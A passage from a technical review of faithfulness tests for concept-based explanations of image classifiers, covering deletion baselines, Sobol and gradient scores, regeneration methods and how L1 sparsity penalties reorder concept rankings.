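| By Sobol index: −4, 3, 2, 1 | 2, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 2.75 |
| Mean of all orders | | 1.00 |

The first deletion in the Sobol order raises the logit from 2 to 6. The area ends up well above the mean for random orders, so this ranking would score worse than chance on C-deletion. The C-μFidelity of the Sobol indices is −0.70. However, the indices correctly measure the size of each concept's effect, since the concept that contributes −4 does move the logit more than any other. A reader who wants to know which concepts have the largest effect in either direction could still prefer this ranking.

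Contributions can be negative even when NMF supplies the concepts, because NMF keeps the coefficients and directions at zero or above but the head's weights can be negative. If no contribution is negative, as for the St Bernard, squaring preserves the order and the Sobol ranking is also optimal. The problem should therefore be smaller on images that clearly belong to the class than on misclassified ones, where some concepts may count heavily against the class under study.

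*Visual-TCAV* (2024) includes an experiment that would detect a wrong sign. It gradually removes one concept from the last layer's feature maps, averages the class logit over 200 images, and compares the areas under the resulting curves by attribution rank. Removing a concept that supports the class should lower the curve, while removing one like the −4 above would raise it, however high that concept ranked.

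The case for Sobol indices rests on a comparison with TCAV scores in CRAFT. Fel and colleagues argue that gradients in neural networks are noisy, and that TCAV's score gets noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output. On more than 100,000 images, ranking concepts by Sobol index gave steeper deletion and insertion curves than ranking them by TCAV score. The result also held for concepts from PCA and two other factorisation methods. Bhusal and colleagues cite this comparison to justify using Sobol indices in FACE.

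The comparison supports Sobol indices over TCAV, but it didn't include a contribution-based score such as gradient times input. At the penultimate layer, the theorem guarantees that gradient times input does no worse than Sobol indices on the logit. Gradient times input also takes much less computation. Fel and colleagues estimate Sobol indices with 32 "designs", or sampled settings of the multipliers, and each design requires roughly one run of the head per concept, so 25 concepts require about 800 runs per image.

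### One ranking per image or one per class

The theorems apply to a single image, because contributions depend on that image's coefficients. The proof extends to class-level rankings if the test uses the same order for every image. The average logit after some deletions is then the bias plus the remaining concepts' average contributions, so the best single order ranks concepts by their average contribution over the class.

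For the two St Bernard photographs, the average contributions are 3.0 for fur, 1.25 for muzzle and 0.4 for grass. Deleting the concepts in that order gives an average area of 1.46, compared with 1.39 when each photograph has its own order. The whole difference comes from the photograph without a muzzle.

Averages also understate the importance of rare concepts. If a concept adds 5 to the logit in a tenth of the images and nothing in the rest, it averages 0.5 and ranks below one that adds 1 in every image. The rare concept may still decide the prediction in the images that contain it.

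Fel and colleagues (2023) use the image-level scores to split class-level importance into two numbers. Prevalence is the number of images in which a concept is the most important one, and reliability is the classifier's accuracy on those images. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the top concept in 90% of the images. Another concept, a pile of round yellow objects, had a reliability of only 40%. The image-level scores also help explain errors. The network had called one orange a lemon because of its peel texture, and a cathedral roof a lemon because of its wedge shape. A C-deletion test can confirm that the peel raised the lemon logit for the orange, but showing that this was a mistake requires the reliability figure or the true label.

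### Why the theorems stop at earlier layers

At an earlier layer, the head is no longer linear, so the contributions don't add up in the way the proof requires.

Step 3 of the proof assumes that some deletion order gives the lowest possible score after every deletion. That assumption is false when either ears or a muzzle is enough. Suppose each has a coefficient of 1, and the head adds them but caps their sum at 1. Grass adds another 0.3, which gives a score of 1.3. If the tester may delete only one concept, grass is the best choice, because deleting it lowers the score to 1.0, while deleting only the ears or only the muzzle changes nothing. If the tester may delete two, the best choice is ears and muzzle, which leaves 0.3. The best pair doesn't include the best single concept, so no order gives the lowest score after both the first and the second deletion.

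The scores that agreed with a linear head now disagree.

| Score | Ears | Muzzle | Grass | Deletion area of the resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| RISE | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

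When the ears and muzzle are both present, their sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either has no effect and the gradient is zero. Fel and colleagues noted in their 2021 work on heat maps that gradients often vanish when the score is near its maximum. Occlusion fails because it deletes only one of the two at a time.

Integrated gradients avoids the problem by starting from zero, where the cap doesn't yet apply. RISE and Sobol indices avoid it by weakening several concepts at once. All three give the order with the smallest area here, 0.75, though RISE scores ears and grass so closely that a small sample of masks could reverse them. The Sobol index did worse than chance in the linear example with a negative contribution, but it is among the best here. Another score could work better with a different head, so at earlier layers the tester has to compare several by experiment.

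Fel and colleagues tested eight scoring methods at four depths of a ResNet50. On average, C-deletion, C-insertion and C-μFidelity all improved at layers closer to the output. This fits the theory, since fewer non-linear steps remain after those layers, although the concepts also change from layer to layer. For their own explanations, they used integrated gradients at the penultimate layer, averaging the gradient over 30 points. Gradient times input would have given the same ranking from a single gradient.

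### Testing contributions inside a non-linear network

Another approach is to build a network in which every logit is a sum of concept contributions, even at an early layer. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, did this with B-cos layers, which have no bias and multiply their input by a matrix that itself depends on the input. For any one image, a stack of such layers amounts to a single matrix. They inserted a sparse autoencoder into the network and ran the remaining layers on its reconstruction, so the model's real output depends only on the concepts. (Despite the similar name, FaCT has no connection with FACE.)

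The contributions in FaCT add up exactly to the logit, but the theorems don't apply because deleting a concept changes the input to the later layers. This changes those layers' matrices, and therefore the contributions of the other concepts. Whether FaCT's contributions give a good deletion order remains to be tested experimentally.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared contribution scores with saliency and Sobol indices on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with eight images per class. All three scores ranked the same concepts at the same layer, so differences between the deletion curves came from the scores, not the dictionary. They recorded the logit of the top class and, because all classes share the concepts, the overall accuracy. Deleting concepts by contribution gave the steepest drop on both measures in a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50. The gap was wider at earlier layers.

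The test conditions probably account for some of that gap. The dictionaries held 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, but the autoencoder allowed at most 32 to have non-zero coefficients at any one position in the image. Most concepts are therefore absent from a given image, and saliency can rank an absent concept highly. Sobol indices take so much compute that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used only four designs instead of CRAFT's 32. Even four designs took more than 32,000 runs per image, and estimates from so few are noisy. Multiplying a zero coefficient changes nothing, so sampling only the concepts present in the image would have freed runs for more designs. The comparison also left out integrated gradients, which would have been the most natural score to compare against at these layers.

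At an early layer, when concepts were deleted in order of contribution, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced the collapse to a few "always-on" concepts, whose coefficients were non-zero in every image. They suspect that these directions store the average activation, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction because it has no bias term. They see the collapse as evidence in favour of their contribution scores, which identified the concepts with the most impact. But a concept that is present in every image does little to explain why the network chose one class over another, and deleting it may damage every prediction.

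They therefore repeated the test at the early layers of both networks without deleting the always-on concepts, and the sudden collapse disappeared. Ranking by contribution still produced a steeper drop in both logit and accuracy than ranking by saliency or Sobol indices. This result is better evidence for the contribution ranking because it concerns the concepts that vary between images.

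## Choosing where and how to delete a concept

The examples so far deleted a concept by setting its coefficient to zero. A tester can also cover the concept in the image or remove it from the network's weights, and the same ranking can produce different curves depending on the deletion method. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, surveyed the deletion tests that came with the main concept methods and found that each concept method used its own test.

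| Method | Where it deletes | How it deletes | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Image | Fills the concept's segments with grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Image | Inpaints the concept's region | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Image | Masks the region in the network's layers | Accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Image | Fills the region with grey | Number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Weights | Sets the concept's parameters to zero | Accuracy |
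| CRAFT | Coefficients | Sets the coefficient to zero | Class logit |

MCD represents a concept by several directions instead of one. HU-MCD builds on MCD but finds concepts with a segmentation model that outlines objects. CDISCO finds its directions with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA.

### Deleting in the image

Deleting a concept from the image tests how the classifier responds to an altered picture, so the result doesn't depend on how well a dictionary rebuilds the activation. But the encoder has to run again after every deletion, so 25 concepts require 26 encoder runs per image instead of one. The tester also has to decide which pixels belong to which concept.

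Grey fill removes a concept's pixels but leaves their outline, so a grey patch in the shape of a dog's head still shows that a dog's head was there. Grey isn't neutral either. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, warn that many fill colours introduce artefacts that can bias the prediction. ACE also segments each image at three resolutions, so its segments can overlap. A pixel on the muzzle can belong to both a small "muzzle" segment and a larger "fur" segment, and greying out either segment also greys out pixels in the other.

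Inpainting fills the hole from its surroundings. Vielhaben, Bluecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, used a classical inpainting algorithm so that the classifier's input would look more like a real photograph than an image with grey patches does. They left out the insertion test because it would need much better inpainting. However, inpainting can put the deleted concept back. If the tester cuts out one patch of fur, the algorithm may fill the hole with surrounding fur. Deep generative models can also fill the hole, but Grobrügge and colleagues note that they can take a lot of computation to train.

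HU-MCD passes the image and a mask through the network together instead of filling in the deleted region. Each layer keeps only the values that depend on the visible part. This is difficult at the edges, where a convolution covers both visible and hidden pixels. Discarding the values computed there shrinks the visible region with every layer, but keeping them lets in some information from the hidden part.

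An earlier version of this masking padded the edges with averages of neighbouring pixels, but Grobrügge and colleagues point out that this could turn a neatly outlined car tyre into a uniform patch. So they start masking only after the first convolution, which lets in a narrow band of pixels from beyond the mask. They call this solution pragmatic and "not flawless". It also requires changes to the network's architecture, so Kumar and Ahuja could test HU-MCD on only one of their models.

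Concepts in an image also differ in size, so deleting a large background region may lower the score simply because it removes more of the picture. Grobrügge and colleagues make this effect visible by plotting accuracy against the share of pixels deleted instead of the number of concepts.

### Deleting in the weights or the coefficients

Deleting a concept from the weights changes the network for every image. With a linear head, the tester can subtract from each class's weights W the part that lies along the concept's direction. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new weights are

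W′ = W − (W · v)v

The head then ignores anything along v, in every photograph and for every class. Kumar and Ahuja's survey says only that CDISCO zeroes the parameters associated with the concept, so CDISCO's exact procedure may differ. If the tester has stored the activations, the edit takes little compute because only the head has to run again. But deleting concepts in a different order for each image requires separate edits for each image. Editing the head suits questions about the network as a whole, such as whether it could still classify dogs without using fur.

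Zeroing a coefficient, as CRAFT does, changes one concept in one image and also needs only the head. It can't delete the residual, the part of the activation that the dictionary didn't reconstruct. Vielhaben and colleagues treat the residual as one more concept, defined as everything perpendicular to the others. With it included, the concepts' contributions at the last layer add up to the actual logit minus the bias. A deletion curve could then start at the classifier's actual output, though the extra concept has no meaning a person could name.

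### Zero, mean and resampled baselines

The baseline is the value that replaces a deleted coefficient. Zero is the usual choice, and it makes sense for NMF, where a coefficient of zero means the concept adds nothing to the activation.

In PCA, a coefficient of zero normally means that an average amount of the concept is present, not that it is absent, because the average activation is subtracted first. Suppose a "grass" direction has a coefficient of 3 in the quarter of photographs that show grass and −1 in the rest, which averages to zero. If its weight is 0.5, zeroing the coefficient in a photograph with grass lowers the logit by 1.5. Moving it to −1, the value for photographs without grass, would lower the logit by 2. In a photograph without grass, zeroing the coefficient raises it from −1 to 0, which adds some of the concept instead of deleting it.

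This matters most for networks whose activations can be negative. Kumar and Ahuja couldn't apply CRAFT to a vision transformer because CRAFT uses NMF, which requires non-negative activations. A tester who switches to PCA for such a network also has to reconsider the baseline.

A mean baseline replaces the coefficient uᵢ with its average over many images, ūᵢ. With a linear head, deletion then lowers the logit by (uᵢ − ūᵢ)wᵢ. This can change which concept matters most. Suppose the average coefficients across all classes are 0.8 for fur, 0.2 for muzzle and 1 for grass.

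| Concept | Drop with zero baseline | Drop with mean baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Muzzle | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Grass | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Fur contributes more to the logit, but the muzzle does more to distinguish this photograph from the average one. Both rankings are valid because they measure importance against different baselines. The importance score has to use the same baseline as the deletion, or the test will give a correct ranking a worse score. If deletion sets a concept to its mean, integrated gradients can start its path from the mean instead of zero.

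The choice of images to average over also matters. If the tester averages only over St Bernards, any concept that all St Bernards share equally has (uᵢ − ūᵢ) = 0, and deleting it does nothing. A class average therefore hides the concepts typical of the class. However, a mean baseline works well for the "always-on" concepts that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found, because it keeps them at their usual value.

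A resampled baseline replaces the concept's coefficient with its value in another, randomly chosen image and averages the resulting scores over many draws. For the logit of a linear head, this matches the mean baseline apart from sampling noise, but the two can differ with a non-linear head. Suppose a coefficient is 0 in half of the images and 4 in the other half, and the head adds 1 to the score only if the coefficient is above 3. The mean baseline sets the coefficient to 2, a value that never occurs, and the head adds nothing. Resampling sets it to 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the head adds 0.5 on average. With 25 concepts and 50 draws per deletion, resampling raises the number of head runs per image from 26 to about 1,250.

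Independent draws can also produce combinations that no image contains, such as a muzzle without fur. The tester could draw only from images that match the remaining concepts, but if nearly every image with this much fur also has a muzzle, the draw will usually put the muzzle back, as inpainting can. Kumar and Ahuja consider averaging over possible values more accurate than using a constant, but the averages take a lot of computation when there are many dimensions.

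### Overlapping concepts

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are unreliable, and one of their two arguments concerns the baseline. The drop in score measures a concept's importance only if the deletion removes all of that concept and leaves the others unchanged. Research on heat maps has shown that the common baselines don't guarantee this for parts of an image. Concept deletion manipulates the network's activations in a similar way, so it doesn't guarantee this for concepts either.

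Zeroing a coefficient leaves all the others unchanged, but this may not meet the requirement because concept directions can overlap. In the invented dictionary, fur is (1, 0, 1, 0) and muzzle is (0, 1, 1, 0), so they share the third unit and lie at an angle of 60 degrees.

The reconstructed St Bernard activation is (2, 1, 3, 4). The amount of it that lies along the fur direction is its dot product with fur divided by fur's squared length, which is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. Zeroing fur's coefficient leaves (0, 1, 1, 4), which still has 0.5 along the fur direction because of the muzzle.

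Removing the fur direction from the weights takes out the remainder too, but it also removes part of the muzzle's contribution. The new St Bernard weights are (0.25, 2, −0.25, 0.1), and the muzzle's weight falls from 2.5 to 1.75. The logit drops by 3.75, of which 3.0 is fur's contribution and 0.75 is the muzzle's. The table gives the drop for each concept when the tester deletes it alone.

| Concept | Drop when its coefficient is zero | Drop when its direction is gone from the weights |
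|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| Muzzle | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Grass | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two deletions rank different concepts first. Grass doesn't overlap with the others, so its drop is the same under both. These results support Kumar and Ahuja's premise that a deletion may not isolate one concept. Some rankings can still be reliable, because a small overlap can't reverse the order of two concepts whose contributions are far apart. A tester can check a ranking by computing the angles between the top-ranked concepts and repeating the test with the other kind of deletion.

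Perpendicular directions would solve the problem, and some methods require them. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) assumes that concept vectors should be perpendicular so that the concepts are as separate as possible. But a network need not store its concepts that way. Vielhaben and colleagues built a version of MCD with perpendicular concepts and found evidence that it was less faithful than the unconstrained version.

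Another approach is to measure the side effects. *SCoCCA* (2026), which also deletes concepts by zeroing coefficients, points out that ablation and insertion scores don't measure what happens to the remaining concepts, so it adds a check for edits that replace one concept with another. The check subtracts the average of the old concept from the original representation and the average of the new concept from the edited one, then measures the angle between the two remainders. If the edit changed only the intended concepts, the remainders should point in nearly the same direction.

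### Activations the network has never produced

Kumar and Ahuja also argue that the altered activation may not resemble the activations of real images. A highly non-linear model behaves unpredictably far from those activations, so its output there may have little to do with how it uses the concept on real images.

Deletion can produce unusual activations. A photograph might never produce a strong muzzle coefficient with no fur, and every full C-deletion curve ends with an activation that has no concepts left. Deleting a direction instead of a coefficient can produce even more unusual activations. In the example, projecting fur out of the activation leaves (−0.5, 1, 0.5, 4), but a layer that ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, can never output −0.5.

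But the premise about unpredictable behaviour fails at the penultimate layer. The head multiplies and adds in the same way wherever the activation lies, so the contributions predict the logit after a deletion exactly. This considerably weakens the objection for logits at that layer. The test still doesn't show how the model would respond to a dog without fur, because a real photograph of a shaved St Bernard would probably change several coefficients, while C-deletion changes only one.

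At earlier layers, the objection has force. Suppose that in every real image the fur coefficient is at least as large as the muzzle coefficient, and that the head computes

score = 1.5 × fur + 2.5 × muzzle + c × max(0, muzzle − fur)

The last term is zero for every real image, so c has no effect on the training loss. With fur at 2 and muzzle at 1, the score is 5.5 whatever c is. Deleting fur changes the score to 2.5 + c. If c is 5, the score rises to 7.5 and fur seems to be evidence against the class. If c is −5, it falls to −2.5 and fur seems very important to the class. The two networks give the same score to every real image, but a deletion test would lead to opposite conclusions about fur.

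Someone could deliberately change a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. Kumar and Ahuja cite work on heat maps in which researchers did this. An audit that relies on unrealistic inputs could therefore miss what the model does in practice.

Unfamiliar inputs can still produce meaningful outputs. Ghorbani and colleagues placed segments of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank canvas, making 100 such images per class. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified over 80% of these collages correctly, though none looked like a real photograph. The reliability of outputs on unrealistic inputs varies, so the tester has to check it for the network in question. Kumar and Ahuja rejected deletion tests on these arguments without checking this for concept deletion. They left deletion tests out of their own experiments and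 tested a different measure of faithfulness, SURF.

### Retraining and imputation

Several methods try to separate a concept's importance from the effect of giving the model an unfamiliar input. They come from work on heat maps, so they need some adaptation for concepts.

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the features and then retrains the model on the altered data. Because the retrained model has been trained on inputs with these deletions, any remaining loss of accuracy shows that the deletion removed useful information. For images, this requires a full training run at every deletion level, but retraining only the linear head for concepts at the penultimate layer would take much less compute.

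But retraining produces a different head from the one being explained. If either ears or a muzzle is enough to recognise a dog, a classifier that originally used only the ears can learn to use the muzzle after the ears are deleted. Accuracy then recovers, so the ears look unimportant. ROAR therefore measures whether the remaining concepts are enough for the task, not whether the original network relied on the deleted one.

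Retraining can also let the model learn from the deletion itself. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) reviews these methods and credits ROAD with showing that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class. ROAD fills in the missing values instead of retraining. The same problem could occur with concepts. If the tester always deletes fur from dogs and wheels from cars, a retrained head can recognise a dog by its missing fur coefficient.

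As a compromise, F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts removed, so the model gets used to gaps without learning anything about the explanation. The test result still applies to the fine-tuned model, so the tester has to show that this model behaves like the original.

### Regenerating the input without the concept

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev regenerate the model's input and leave the model unchanged. They studied detectors that score surveillance footage for unusual events. The input to these detectors is a list of features that another network, such as CLIP, computes from the video. Their method, ETU, works in four steps.

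1. A network turns the features into a graph of agents, actions and outcomes. In one video, the graph linked a pickup truck and police officers to a collision and an arrest, and those to a stop and a restraint.
2. It compresses the graph into a single vector, the embedding.
3. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise, adds noise to the original features and rebuilds them with the embedding as a guide.
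4. The diffusion model rebuilds them again with some nodes masked out of the graph, and the tester compares the detector's performance on the two versions.

Comparing two regenerated versions keeps the effect of regeneration itself out of the result, much as starting a C-deletion curve at the reconstruction keeps out reconstruction error. The diffusion model trains only on complete graphs, so it can't learn to exaggerate the effect of a mask.

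The main experiment ran six detectors on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos. Each detector's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random abnormal frame above a random normal one, in points out of 100. Regeneration alone changed the AUC by at most 0.30 points. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev then removed the chains of nodes that lead to an outcome, and as a control removed the same number of nodes at random. They repeated this with two altered versions of the method. The table gives the range of AUC points lost across the detectors.

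| Version of the method | Outcome chains removed | Same number of random nodes removed |
|---|---|---|
| ETU | 4.23 to 6.78 | −1.45 to 1.13 |
| Diffusion model also trained to make masked versions differ | −2.10 to 42.81 | 9.56 to 42.48 |
| Embedding not trained to react to the masks | 0.23 to 2.22 | 0.30 to 1.00 |

With ETU, removing the outcome chains hurt every detector more than removing random nodes, and all six confidence intervals for the difference excluded zero. The size of the change to the features doesn't explain this, because in the median video the random deletion moved them further from the full version (a cosine similarity of 0.955, against 0.977 for the outcome chains). The average loss was still 5.76 points for the outcome chains and −0.17 for the random nodes. This comparison answers the off-distribution objection more directly than a random order of deletion alone, because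 it also measures how far each deletion moves the input.

The altered versions show that such a test can easily mislead. When the diffusion model had learned to make masked versions differ, random deletions did at least as much damage as deleting the outcome chains in several detectors. Without the random control, a tester might have taken a 42.81-point loss as strong evidence.

The third row raises a problem for ETU itself. The contrast appears only if training has made the embedding sensitive to outcome chains and insensitive to background nodes. But this training also used the labels to keep the embedding of normal videos nearly the same when their outcome chains were removed. The mask therefore affects abnormal and normal videos differently by design, which could lower the AUC by itself. However, the gap persisted when D'Amicantonio and Bondarev looked only at abnormal videos. Removing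 outcome chains caused drops of 7.13 to 14.63 points, while the effect of removing random nodes ranged from a 4.65-point gain to a 3.18-point drop. They gave no confidence intervals for that comparison.

The deletion is also incomplete. Regeneration starts from a noisy copy of the original features, and much of their content evidently survives the noise, since rebuilding them without a graph changed the AUC by at most 0.15 points. Removing the outcome chains lowered the AUC by only 0.36 to 1.09 points with less noise, and by 10.79 to 19.41 points with more. The loss therefore depends on the noise level the tester chooses, so only losses measured at the same level can be usefully compared.

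The graph also depends on the vision-language model whose output it approximates, not only on the video. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev tried three such models on the same videos, the models agreed fairly well on the nodes but little on the links between them. The researchers therefore interpret the loss as the detector's dependence on the content that the graph controls, and don't claim to remove a concept.

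### Matching the deletion to the question

| Question | Suitable deletion | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does a score rank these concepts correctly at the penultimate layer? | Set coefficients to zero and record the logit | Check the angles between top concepts |
| What sets this image apart from others? | Replace coefficients with their mean over all classes | Use the same baseline in the importance score |
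| Could the network manage without this concept in any image? | Remove the direction from the weights | Report how the other concepts' weights change |
| Does the classifier react when the concept disappears from the picture? | Inpaint or mask the region | Compare with random regions of the same area |
| Do the other concepts carry the same information? | Delete the concept and retrain the head | Don't attribute the result to the original head |
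| Does a non-linear model depend on this content? | Regenerate its input without the content | Delete the same amount at random and measure how far each deletion moves the input |

For an early layer of an image classifier, regeneration may need more compute than the tester has. The tester can instead run the test with both a zero and a mean baseline, which takes less compute. If the ranking beats random orders under only one baseline, the tester should report both results rather than choose one afterwards.

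## How a sparsity penalty reorders concepts

People who build concept explanations usually want short ones, so many train with a sparsity penalty, which pushes some values in the explanation to zero. The penalty also changes the values that stay nonzero, which can change the concept ranking that C-deletion tests.

### Four meanings of "sparse"

Papers use "sparse" for four different properties of a concept explanation.

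| What is sparse | Meaning | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | The method learns few concepts | The researcher chooses a small k |
| Coefficients | Few concepts have a non-zero coefficient in any one image | A penalty, gate or limit applied to each image |
| Class weights | Few concepts have a non-zero weight for a class | A penalty on the final linear layer |
| Importance scores | A few concepts hold most of the total importance | Can occur without any penalty |

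An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. The FaCT dictionaries, for example, were very large but had sparse coefficients. In the St Bernard example, no coefficient or weight is zero, but fur and muzzle supply 93% of the logit. (The Gini index is one way to measure that concentration.)

*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) similarly sorts sparse concept bottleneck models by what they make sparse. Some make the concept scores for each image sparse, others make the matrix of class weights sparse, and a few do both. A zero concept score removes a concept from the explanation of one image, while a zero class weight removes it from every explanation of that class.

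### Penalties on class weights

A penalty on class weights matters when those weights are fitted to data, as in concept bottleneck models and in surrogates that predict a classifier's logit from its concept coefficients. With a linear head at the penultimate layer, the weights follow directly from the dictionary, so no fitting is needed.

Suppose a linear model predicts the logit y from the coefficients u₁ to uₖ over N images, and all of these have an average of zero. The most common penalty, L1, adds up the absolute weights:

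loss(w) = (1/2N) × Σ (y − u₁w₁ − … − uₖwₖ)² + λ(|w₁| + … + |wₖ|)

The first term is half the mean squared error. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced this combination and named it the lasso. He wanted a method that sets some weights to exactly zero, as subset selection does, but is less sensitive to small changes in the data.

The table compares L1 with the main alternatives in the simplest case, where the coefficients are uncorrelated across images and each has variance 1. Here w is the weight the model would have without a penalty.

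| Method | What it adds to the squared error | Resulting weight, for positive w |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (lasso) | λ × sum of absolute weights | w − λ, or 0 if w is below λ |
| L2 (ridge) | (λ₂/2) × sum of squared weights | w/(1 + λ₂) |
| Elastic net | Both of the above | (w − λ)/(1 + λ₂), or 0 if w is below λ |
| L0 | λ × number of non-zero weights | w if it is above √(2λ), otherwise 0 |
| TopK | A limit of k non-zero weights | w if it is among the k largest, otherwise 0 |

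Unlike ridge, which never sets a weight to zero, L0 and TopK set some weights to zero and leave the rest at full size. When concepts are correlated, however, solving either exactly may require searching a huge number of subsets. L1 is popular largely because it avoids this search.

The effect of a given λ depends on the formula it appears in. Some papers leave out the ½ in front of the squared error, so L1 subtracts λ/2 instead of λ. Others don't divide the squared error by the number of images, so the same λ has less effect on a larger dataset.

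Learned gates are another way to get zeros. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a concept's score. In Panousis and Marcos's models, a matrix computes every gate from the image's embedding, so each image has its own set of active gates. They trained the gates in three ways:

- With L1, a sigmoid function produces the gate. Its output is never exactly zero, so a threshold has to decide which gates count as active.
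- With L0, random noise enters the sigmoid during training. The method then stretches the output beyond the range from 0 to 1 and clips it, so that a gate can reach exactly 0 or 1.
- With the Bernoulli method, the model learns the probability that each gate is open and draws it at random.

A closed gate sets a concept's contribution to zero even if the concept has a large class weight. A tester who ranks concepts by class weight may therefore start by deleting concepts whose gates are already closed for that image.

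### Soft-thresholding and scale

The L1 result in the table comes from a short derivation. With uncorrelated concepts of variance 1, the loss splits into a separate problem for each concept. If w* is the weight without a penalty, the problem is to minimise

½(w − w*)² + λ|w|

For positive w, the slope of this function is w − w* + λ, which is zero at w = w* − λ. If w* is smaller than λ, that point is negative, so the slope is positive for every positive w and the minimum is at zero. Negative weights work the same way with the signs reversed. This rule is called soft-thresholding.

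L1 subtracts the same amount from the size of every weight, stopping at zero. At λ = 0.2, weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.4, 0.3 and 0. Concepts whose weights remain nonzero keep their order, and the rest tie at zero. This shortens the ranking, because any order among the tied concepts is arbitrary.

L1 can reorder concepts simply because their coefficients have different variances. If a coefficient has variance σ², the squared-error term becomes ½σ²(w − w*)², and L1 subtracts λ/σ² from |w*|, so it shrinks low-variance coefficients more.

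In the St Bernard example, fur has a weight of 1.5 and the muzzle 2.5. Suppose both coefficients have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. A penalty of λ = 0.3 then lowers the weights to 1.2 and 2.2. The coefficients in the photograph are 2 and 1, so fur contributes 2.4 and the muzzle 2.2, and fur still ranks first.

Rescaling fur as in the saliency example doubles its direction and halves its coefficients. Its weight becomes 3.0, the variance of its coefficients falls to 0.25, and the L1 penalty subtracts 1.2 from the weight instead of 0.3. Fur's contribution is 1 × 1.8 = 1.8, so it ranks below the muzzle. With a penalty, even a ranking by contribution depends on how the dictionary happens to divide size between coefficients and directions.

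The usual remedy is to standardise each coefficient by dividing it by its standard deviation before fitting. Tibshirani assumes standardised variables throughout. The L1 penalty then shrinks each standardised weight towards zero by λ, so uncorrelated concepts whose weights stay nonzero keep the same order as before the penalty.

A penalty on unstandardised coefficients shrinks the weights of rare concepts most, because rare concepts have low variance. Suppose two concepts each have a coefficient of 1 when present and 0 when absent. With λ = 0.01, a concept present in half the images loses 0.04 from its weight, and one present in 1% of images loses 1.01. Standardising reduces these losses to 0.02 and 0.10, measured on the original scale. The rare concept still loses five times as much, even if it determines the prediction in every image that contains it.

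### Correlated concepts

Concepts correlate when their coefficients rise and fall together across images. A dog's nose and muzzle, for example, nearly always appear in the same photographs. Correlation differs from overlap between concept directions, though the two can occur together.

Suppose three concepts have true weights of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.60, and all their coefficients have variance 1. Concepts 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.95, and concept 3 is independent of both. There is enough data to ignore noise.

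At the minimum of the L1 loss, every concept with a positive weight has a covariance of exactly λ with the model's remaining error. If concepts 1 and 2 fall short of their true weights by d₁ and d₂, this gives two equations:

- for concept 1: d₁ + 0.95d₂ = λ
- for concept 2: 0.95d₁ + d₂ = λ

Their solution is d₁ = d₂ = λ/1.95. Concept 3 has no partner, so its shortfall is λ. The weights are therefore

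w₁ = 0.50 − λ/1.95, w₂ = 0.45 − λ/1.95, w₃ = 0.60 − λ

for as long as all three are positive. Concept 3 loses almost twice as much as each of the others.

| λ | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Ranking by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.449 | 0.399 | 0.500 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.372 | 0.322 | 0.350 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 0.40 | 0.295 | 0.245 | 0.200 | 1, 2, 3 |
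| 0.60 | 0.192 | 0.142 | 0 | 1, 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.028 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Concept 3 falls from first to second place at λ = 0.205 and to third at 0.308. At 0.60 it disappears, while the other two remain. If all three concepts were independent, concept 3 would stay first and disappear last.

As the penalty grows, the ranking depends less on the size of each concept's own effect and more on how well the concept predicts the logit by itself. The last concept left under L1 is the one with the largest covariance with the logit. Concept 1 can substitute for concept 2, so its covariance with the logit is 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.93, compared with 0.60 for concept 3.

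C-deletion removes one concept and leaves its partner in place, so in an image where all three coefficients are 1, deleting concept 3 lowers the true logit most. But a strongly penalised ranking would put concept 3 last or leave it out.

For two concepts with correlation ρ and positive weights, an L1 penalty subtracts λ/(1 + ρ) from each weight. A negative correlation therefore shrinks the weights more: each loses 2λ at ρ = −0.5, compared with λ when the concepts are uncorrelated. Concepts that seldom appear together, such as floppy ears and pointed ears, can lose more weight than unrelated ones if both support the class.

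The order within such a pair stays the same. Tibshirani showed that L1 shrinks the weights of two standardised variables by equal amounts, whatever their correlation, until one reaches zero. With three or more correlated variables, L1 can reverse a weight's sign, and a concept that lowers the logit would then appear in the explanation as one that raises it.

### Near-duplicates and the elastic net

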